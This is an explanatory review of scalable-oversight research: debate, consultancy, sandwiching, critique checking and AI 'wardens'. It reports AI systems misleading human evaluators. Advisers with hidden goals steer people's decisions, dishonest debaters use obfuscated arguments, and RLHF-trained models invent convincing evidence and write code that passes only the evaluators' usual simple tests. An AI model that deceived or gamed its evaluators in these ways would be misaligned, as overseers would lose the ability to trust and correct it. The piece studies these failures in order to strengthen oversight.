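Checking a comment is harder than deciding whether to accept its verdict, as *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) shows. It contains five datasets of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with experts marking which solutions were flawed and what was wrong with them. The researchers tested models, and in some cases human experts, on judging whether a solution was flawed and on identifying the flaw. GPT-4o was about as good as other leading models at judging whether difficult science solutions were flawed, but worse at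 identifying the flaws.

The task in the programming dataset comes closest to checking a critique. Each item pairs a proposed program with an argument that the program is correct or incorrect, and the evaluator has to decide whether the argument is right.

| Programming task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a program is correct (F1 score) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Judge whether an argument about a program reaches the right verdict (F1 score) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
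| Explain what is wrong with a bad argument | 77% | 60% |
| Explain what is wrong with an argument that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason | 40% | 26% |

The F1 score combines two measures: the share of items an evaluator labels correct that really are correct, and the share of all correct items that the evaluator finds. A perfect score is 1.

Experts were very good at judging the programs, but they explained the fault in only 26% of the arguments that were right for the wrong reason. In code review, a comment like this would correctly tell the developer that a change is broken but direct them to fix the wrong part. An evaluator who checks only the verdict would keep the comment. The 26% may understate the experts' skill, because experts often disagreed with each other about these arguments and the researchers used a language model to decide whether two explanations described the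 same problem. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the best current ones would probably score higher.

Some evaluators check an AI's claim by asking another AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One scientist reported using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to check a reviewer's claim about a paper's code. Another thought an AI reviewer's claim seemed correct but could not be certain because they had not read all of the code. Using a second AI is quicker than reading the code, but the evaluator then depends on the two systems not making the same mistake.

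### Four people, one critique

Evaluators who start from the same critique may agree because of it. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, tried out a procedure in which an AI criticises a scientific paper and people rate it. Their trial had four human supervisors and one paper, which the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected in 2025 after its reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a critique without a rating, and each supervisor rated the paper after reading the critique. The supervisors gave 5, 5, 5 and 6, the scores just below and just above the threshold for acceptance.

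Wang and colleagues suggest that the detailed list of strengths and weaknesses may have moved everyone's ratings towards the middle. With one paper and four people, the agreement could also be due to chance, and the study had no comparison group of new reviewers who read the paper without the critique. The narrower range also doesn't show that the ratings were worse, because nobody knows what rating the paper deserved.

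The supervisors could consult the paper, and two did. Both gave it a 5. Of the two who relied on the critique alone, one gave it a 5 and the other a 6. All four found the task easier than an ordinary review, and three thought the procedure improved the quality of their work. The fourth, who had opened the paper, thought the procedure made the work worse and worried that the critique might be biased or not properly validated.

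## Human judges of debates between AIs

The contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts mostly deleted comments and seldom added any, so problems the critic had missed usually went unmentioned. In a debate, a second AI looks for omissions and is more likely to win if it finds them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Only one system can win, and developers would train both to do so.

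In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport, and now only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough.

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. All the points and counterpoints relevant to a question such as where to go on holiday would form a huge tree, but if both debaters are strong, the one branch they choose to argue over is evidence about the rest. This depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues call central and say only experiments can settle.

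### What a judge limited to quick checks can decide

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a program, H, that can only make quick checks, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

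| What the judge receives | When the answer is yes | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question q | H(q) accepts | P |
| The question and one proof x | there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| A claim x and an opponent's reply y | there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose length can grow with the question | there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ … such that H accepts | PSPACE |

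A giant sudoku is an NP question because a judge can quickly check a completed grid, even though filling it in may be very hard. PSPACE covers every question a computer can answer with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length. A single list of moves can't prove that the player has a forced win, because a winning strategy needs an answer to every reply the opponent could make. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains many questions outside NP, though nobody has proved it.

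The words "for every" in the table describe the opponent's contribution. The judge sees only one reply to each claim, but an opponent who plays perfectly will choose a reply that defeats the claim if one exists. A claim that survives a perfect opponent's reply would therefore survive every possible reply.

Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She has to split her count, and says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the count for 9 to 16. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the count for 13 to 16. She then says there is one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the last pair, and Alice has to name the prime. She says 15. To see that Alice is wrong, the judge only has to check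 three small sums and that 15 is 3 × 5. For a range up to a billion, the same procedure would take about thirty rounds.

Bob found the lie, so the judge didn't have to. If Bob had disputed the count for 1 to 8 instead, Alice would have defended a true statement and won, even though her total was false.

### What the theorem takes for granted in the judge

The judge must not make systematic mistakes about the final claim. Alice chose where to put her extra prime, so if she knew the judge believed 15 to be prime, she could steer the debate to that number and win. Occasional mistakes would do less harm, since she couldn't plan around them.

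An experiment by Irving and colleagues shows a similar effect with a machine as judge. They trained a small neural network to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. They then had two players, one honest and one lying, each commit to a digit and take turns revealing pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. The network's errors on random pixels were spread over many digits, while the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s. Passing off a 5 as an 8 was particularly easy. The researchers suspect that the rules helped the liar, because players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

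Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias in human judges, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They suggest majority votes, selecting better judges, and training them. A majority vote would help with mistakes that judges make independently, but not with a prejudice that most of them share.

The judge must also understand the question. The theorem assumes that the question is fixed and that H applies it correctly, but a person may misread it or may not have decided what they want. Alice's point about the passport matters only because the traveller intends to leave soon. A judge who forgot the departure date could reach the wrong verdict even after a perfect debate.

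The judge doesn't need to understand every term in the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, and the judge checks whether it follows logically, even though some of its words are unfamiliar. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

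### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Bob could expose Alice because he knew the true count for every range. Real debaters have limited computing power, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit this by giving a long argument for a false conclusion. Every step looks plausible and at least one is wrong, but neither debater knows which. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

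Suppose an argument has a hundred steps and one is false. The honest debater is sure the conclusion is wrong but can only guess where the flaw is, with a 1% chance of being right. If the judge requires an objector to identify the false step, the bad argument nearly always wins. If the judge accepts the objection that there must be a mistake somewhere, anybody can defeat a sound argument of the same length. Questioning the dishonest debater doesn't help, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

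Later theoretical work reduces what the honest side has to compute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, describes debates in which the side with the correct answer has the advantage even when it can do only limited computation. In 2025 the same three researchers addressed obfuscated arguments with prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each of them, and the prover has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. The estimator can therefore express doubt without locating the flaw.

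The guarantee holds only if the correct answer has a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the steps hardly change the probability of the conclusion. A chain of a hundred steps that must all be true is not stable. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 37% chance, but at 99.9% per step it has a 90% chance. Few people could tell a 99% step from a 99.9% step by reading it. When the only known argument for an answer is a long chain like this, the guarantee does not apply, and a judge who accepts the conclusion because each step seemed fine is making the mistake that lets obfuscated arguments succeed.

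### Experiments with human judges

The early experiments with people used reading comprehension because it let researchers give the debaters information that the judge lacked. Most of the texts were science-fiction stories, and the questions came from QuALITY, a dataset in which readers with plenty of time find the answer but hurried readers often don't.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for a correct and an incorrect answer to each question about a story, and to select short excerpts from the story as evidence. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to search a story of about 5,000 words. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate when they also had the excerpts. Adding the arguments to the excerpts did not clearly help. In a follow-up survey,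 a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments, but mistrust did not correlate with accuracy.

These arguments didn't respond to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added rebuttals. Sixteen judges, chosen for their performance in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment. With the story and excerpts, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.5% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they answered 72.2% correctly and 20.7% incorrectly. The difference could be due to chance.

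One question asked about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. Both debaters quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. One concluded that the ship wanted to deliver them to its masters unharmed, and the other that the masters were bounty hunters. The quotation was genuine, so checking it could not show which answer was right. The deciding fact was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and no excerpt can prove that something is missing from the story. A judge who can't read the story has to rely on the opposing debater to point out the absence. If the story did mention bounty hunters, the debater arguing for them would presumably have quoted the passage.

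In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Software verified that the quotations were word for word, and the judge decided when to end the debate. On average, judges saw only 3.5% of the story before reaching a verdict.

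The researchers compared debate with a baseline they called consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who is told to argue for a particular answer. The assigned answer is correct half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge believed it 40% of the time.

With GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 provided fewer quotations than people did and often repeated them. It was also bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

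Michael and colleagues looked for the reasons judges got about two dozen of the debates between people wrong, and often found several for one debate. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before anybody could answer the opening statements, and in 17% the judge misread the question. In consultancies, which have no opposing debater, the most common problem was that the judge failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant (52%). An opponent removes most of that burden, but judges still have to pay attention to what the opponent points out and allow time for a reply.

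Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. A tool marked quotations that exactly matched the story as verified, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. People were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. In earlier research, people who could read the whole story scored 89% on a slightly broader set of questions. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy.

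Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way of finding out. A program checked that quotations were genuine, but the judge still had to decide whether they supported the claim, and relied on the other debater for any missing context.

The judges' confidence also helped show which verdicts were likely to be right. In debates where they couldn't ask questions, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time, so confidence was somewhat less reliable there, even though both experiments used the same kind of story.

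### How much of the gain comes from the comparison

In consultancy, the expert argues for a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. The same judge would score 90% with an ordinary assistant that is right 90% of the time. Michael and colleagues chose consultancy as a worst case for training on human feedback. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy in their study shows that an opponent protects judges against an expert who is often instructed to mislead them, but not that debate beats an honest but fallible assistant. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) adds that this baseline can't be used to measure how much simply knowing a capable model's real answer biases the judge.

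The experiments also differed in judges' access to the evidence. Judges in the 2022 experiments could search the story themselves, and arguments did not help them. In the later experiments, judges couldn't read the story, and debate showed them passages they would not otherwise have seen, so some of the improvement probably came from seeing more evidence rather than judging it better. Khan and colleagues' 60% baseline is likewise the score of people who couldn't read the story, so it is weak evidence of how well evaluators do when they can open the code or document they are reviewing.

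Debates about stories also can't show how prior beliefs affect judges, since nobody has a firm opinion about a plot they haven't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested for belief bias with 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of its 68 participants held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. Participants judged whether a claim was true, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant, and then judged the claim again.

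| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, judges with mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, judges with mainstream views | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Debate, judges with sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, judges with sceptical views | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The debate rows compare people's judgments with their own earlier ones, which is closer to comparing assisted with unaided evaluation than the story experiments are. Judges gained about seven points, but their final verdicts were still wrong three times in ten. They were overconfident after both procedures, though less so after debates. The sceptics improved after debates as much as the others, so prior beliefs did not prevent people from learning from a debate, at least in this small group.

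Consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer, could lead judges to abandon correct answers. When judges had started with the correct answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they kept the correct answer only 49.3% of the time. Among judges with mainstream views, the figure was 39.5%.

### When the judge is also a model

Much of the recent work on debate replaces the human judge with a weaker AI model, which is cheaper and lets researchers run many more debates. These studies do not measure how well people judge. Khan and colleagues used model judges and found that as persuasiveness increased, the judges' accuracy rose in debates and fell in consultancies. Accuracy rose in debates because the debater with the correct answer gained more from the extra persuasiveness than its opponent did.

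In 2025, Engels and colleagues tested how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate and a search for hidden backdoors in code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen model became stronger.

Elasky and colleagues' own study covers a case closer to code review, because the judge sees everything. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, and a critic comments on it and is free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with a consultancy in which the proposer defends its own answer, so no model is told to lie.

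Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. The average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising wrong ones, rose by 7 to 16 percentage points. The judges mainly became better at rejecting wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no reliable difference. Those critics were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked the solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

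From only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that a critic helps when it knows more than the judge and the judge treats its statements as claims to verify. This is worth testing on people, since the summarisation experiment at OpenAI couldn't show whether evaluators searched less once they had a list of critiques. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference to the judges' accuracy. Rebuttals might still matter if developers used debates to train the models, as they would in the safety case that some researchers have built on debate.

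### Delegating distrust to a third AI

Outside these experiments, a person usually talks to one AI, with no opponent to object. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second AI could help the person notice manipulation. Their "warden" model reads the conversation and privately warns the person when it detects manipulation. It can't block or edit messages, and the person makes the final decision.

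Each of 120 participants worked through four scenarios with an AI adviser: choosing a job candidate, giving a coding assistant access to files, picking a business plan to present to a board, and investing in one of three funds. The adviser had a hidden goal in two scenarios, such as selling the fund with the highest broker's fee, and was honest in the other two. Half of the design included a warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was a weaker model than the adviser, Gemini 3 Flash.

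The manipulative adviser succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for investments, 39 for file access and 38 for the board presentation. For hiring it was 19 points, which was too small to rule out chance.

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring scenario, it often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the decision. In the investment scenario, it sometimes presented honest advice to choose the fund with the best expected return as manipulation. Some of this caution was harmless, since people who refused the coding assistant access to a folder often offered to send it the file it needed.

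The balance between these effects depends on how common manipulation is. If a wrongly rejected honest adviser costs as much as a successful manipulation, the warden reduces the total harm only when

share of manipulative advisers × 35.0 > share of honest advisers × 8.6

This requires about one adviser in five to be manipulative, and in the experiment half were. Where manipulation is much rarer, a warden like this one would be worth having only if a successful manipulation did far more damage than rejecting a good suggestion, as it might when an AI asks for access to someone's files.

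Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, though they had little experience of similar systems. They would have needed to doubt it when it misread honest advice, but they had no error rate to go by. Wachowiak and colleagues don't yet know whether the content of the warnings helped people or whether just having a warden made them more careful. When they replaced the people with AI models, full explanations worked much better than a fixed notice that there was a risk, but the models followed the warden's advice far more closely than people did. The warden was always trying to help, so the experiment did not test whether people would notice one that was misleading them.

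## Evaluators who know less than the model

The judges in the story debates lacked information because researchers had hidden it from them. An evaluator can also have all the information and still not know enough law, medicine or mathematics to judge a model's answer. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed studying this problem with a method called "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task that a model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without help from the experts or from anything written on the subject. At the end, the experts mark the results.

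*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) illustrates the idea with Cotra's example about medical advice. A language model has learned from more medical research than any clinician could read, along with debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training try to get only sound advice from it. They might accept an answer only if the model gives it consistently, however they word the question, and supports it with reasonable-sounding evidence. This isn't guaranteed to work, but clinicians can check afterwards whether it did. If the model were better than every clinician, nobody could do that check.

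### Chatting with an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, simplified Cotra's design. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. All the questions had four options. Some came from MMLU, a collection of school- to professional-level exam questions, and the others were about QuALITY stories, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question.

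| Share of questions answered correctly | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 written-out attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

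People who could chat with the model beat both the model and their own unaided scores, but did worse than the experts. The results come from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues hired five and removed the one who did far better alone than the others (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). Removing them was reasonable, since sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. But both scored higher without the model than the average participant did with it.

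On exam questions, participants learned to trust the model for facts but to doubt its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions and facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. They also gave the model each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation each time, to see whether its answers contradicted each other. On the stories, participants asked for a quotation and looked it up.

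The researchers told participants the correct answer after every question, an advantage that evaluators of hard tasks lack. Accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work, so the feedback may not have helped much. But it meant that participants didn't have to decide for themselves when their method was reliable enough to use, which is one of the main difficulties sandwiching is meant to test.

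The model also made people more confident. On exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the weighted vote of the four participants reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

### A rule that requires no checking

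In their paper on confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues offer a less encouraging explanation for the gain on exam questions. A person could answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. The pair would then beat both the person and the model, even though the person never judged anything the model said.

A rough calculation shows that this rule can produce a gain about as large as the one observed. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guesses among four options on the rest. They would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or about 57%, which is what participants scored alone. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions too, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%. The assisted participants scored 75.4%. The assumptions are crude, since questions that people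 find hard are probably harder for the model as well.

For the stories, the same calculation gives about 72%, and participants scored 76.8%. They may have gained the extra points by looking up quotations or getting better answers from the model than it gave when asked directly.

The conversations fit this explanation. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from the experiment and a repeat of it. On exam questions, participants who answered correctly had taken an average of 4.5 turns in the conversation, and those who answered wrongly had taken 5.6. In the repeat, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On the stories, the length of the conversation made no reliable difference. These results don't show that questioning the model did harm, because people probably asked more when they didn't know the answer and so were more likely to get it wrong. But cross-examining the model did not make up for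 missing knowledge.

The rule becomes less useful as models improve, because it works only while the person knows some answers that the model doesn't.

### When the model is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, whose answers participants were unlikely to know. Each question had two options.

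In the chat study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, one from each subject. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants first gave their own answer and a probability that it was right. They then questioned the model, using no other source, and answered again. The instructions included the tactics that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants. Before they started, half the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

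On their own, participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's original answer.

Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, a catch rate of 37.5%. The overall score then implies that participants gave wrong answers to about 18% of the questions the model had got right. Catching the model's errors raised their score by about nine points and rejecting its correct answers lowered it by about thirteen, which accounts for the four-point loss.

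More generally, suppose that the model is right on a share *a* of the questions, and that the evaluator catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly rejects a share *w* of its correct answers. The evaluator's accuracy is

a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

This is higher than *a* only if c / w is greater than a / (1 − a). With a model that is right 75% of the time, an evaluator must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The participants were only about twice as likely. As models improve, evaluators must be better at telling wrong answers from right ones before acting on their doubts helps. The ratio must exceed nine for a model that is right 90% of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time.

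Knowing the assistant's overall error rate is therefore not enough to judge when to distrust it. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, but to decide which of the four answers to doubt, they needed some sign that a particular answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations that ended in a correct answer despite the model's original error. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had argued for the correct answer this time. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

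Participants who read arguments for both answers moved less strongly towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis of those questions, so it needs repeating. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the arguments did not reliably increase how much participants improved between their first and last answers. Participants who read them also gave less accurate probabilities, perhaps because the others had confidently deferred to a model that was usually right. Evaluators who want to catch errors may benefit from seeing the argument for the other answer even when their average score hardly changes.

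### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

Participants in the chat study had about seven minutes per question and nothing to check the model against. In the research study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks and could search the internet, without AI tools, for about 20 minutes per question. They saw an answer and argument from GPT-4, and the answer was again right 75% of the time. Half of them also received a list of questions GPT-4 suggested they look into.

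People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. A separate group of ten, who searched the internet without AI help, were right 73% of the time. None of the three groups beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting GPT-4's answer.

The list may have failed because it wasn't very good. Experts judged that only about 40% of its questions would lead a non-expert to something useful. In the first wave, participants with the list did slightly worse than those without it. In the second wave, the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and gave participants more time to research, and the difference disappeared.

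Recchia and colleagues asked participants for a probability before they saw the AI's answer, after they read it, and after their research. On average, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong, and the bonus did not prevent this. The researchers suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims.

A wrong argument usually contains many true statements, so confirming one of them is only weak evidence that the argument is right. Suppose each background claim is true 95% of the time in an argument for a right answer and 90% of the time in an argument for a wrong one. Someone who starts out 75% confident and confirms five such claims should end up about 80% confident. If they treat the five confirmations as strong evidence, they will be far too confident. They would learn much more by checking the claim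 on which the two answers differ.

One of the study's questions shows how an evaluator can find that claim. The question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed in only one word, *klaku* in one and *krixa* in the other, so a person who speaks no Lojban can ignore the rest and look up those two words. But subject knowledge helps an evaluator choose what to check, as well as check it. In a legal question, for example, the answer may depend on an exception missing from the argument, and a person without legal training may not know that there is an exception to look for.

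The scores of the ten people who worked without an AI varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI held anyone back, but the spread suggests that some people are much better than others at researching unfamiliar subjects, as Bowman and colleagues' two excluded participants were at their tasks. Recchia and colleagues tried to teach GPT-4o this skill by training it on records of the two best researchers' work, but it did no better than when asked directly.

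The participants' professional background did not predict their success. But few had experience in medicine or law, and a doctor would have had an advantage on only about a quarter of the questions. The study therefore provides little evidence about how much real expertise would help.

Recchia and colleagues expect a similar bias in safety work. An evaluator deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals already knows what the model will claim, and has usually seen it be right about many other things. The evaluator may therefore lean towards believing it before checking.

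### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The models in these studies were not trained against the people who judged them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when training rewards a model for winning approval. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge answers about QuALITY stories, and ten students with Python experience to judge programs. The story evaluators saw the full text, two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument, and had three minutes to decide. The program evaluators had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Neither group had an AI assistant.

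For the stories, Wen and colleagues trained the model in two ways, once with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward model built from the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. For the programming tasks, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because they had noticed that evaluators typically ran two or three simple tests.

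| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models themselves hardly became more accurate. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than tossing a coin. The evaluators weren't trying less hard, since those judging programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before the training.

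Training made the models' mistakes harder to recognise. Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. Wrong programs had failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they often passed all of the evaluator's tests. They also had fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first and were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their tests even more.

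Checks that catch errors in ordinary outputs can therefore stop working once training has rewarded outputs that pass them. An evaluator who always runs the same few simple tests is predictable. Varying the tests and working out unusual cases from the task specification would make the evaluator's checks harder to exploit, though Wen and colleagues did not test this.

Later work has cast doubt on how naturally the effect arises. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task were never given the story. The model in training was given only the beginning, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. In those cases the model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the model could improve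 its score only by sounding better.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original set-up, they too saw the reward rise while accuracy fell slightly, which is a sign of cheating. They then switched to a newer model, gave both models the whole story, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the sign of cheating disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, although accuracy stayed near chance. The original result seems to depend on details of the set-up.

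The critics did not repeat the human part of the experiment or retrain the programming model. In the programming task, about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code. But in a longer version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programs. The original researchers reply in the same post that cutting inputs short is common in practice. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

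Both sides agree that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people, but they disagree about how often ordinary training does this. The critique doesn't undermine the evaluators' results, because they had the whole story and still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers after the model was trained. Three minutes was too short for them to check a fluent argument against 5,000 tokens of text (a token is a short word or part of a word).

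### Ruling out one answer

All these evaluators had to judge a whole answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) only need evaluators to rule out answers in their own field. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't in the heart. They show that developers can estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments, even if nobody knows the right answers.

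Suppose each question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist's field. For every question, the organiser picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the organiser has the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the organiser can rule out one wrong option, and each wrong option was equally likely to be ruled out.

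Now take the questions on which a specialist ruled out an option, and let A be the model's accuracy. When the model is right, it never picks the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the ruled-out one is 1 in K − 1. The rate r at which the model picks the ruled-out option is therefore

r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

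and rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

With four options, a model that picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time (r = 0.10) has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. Yin and colleagues write the estimate as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where K is the number of options and q is the rate at which the model avoids the ruled-out option. Since q is 1 − r, the two formulas are equivalent, and here 3 × 0.90 − 2 also gives 70%.

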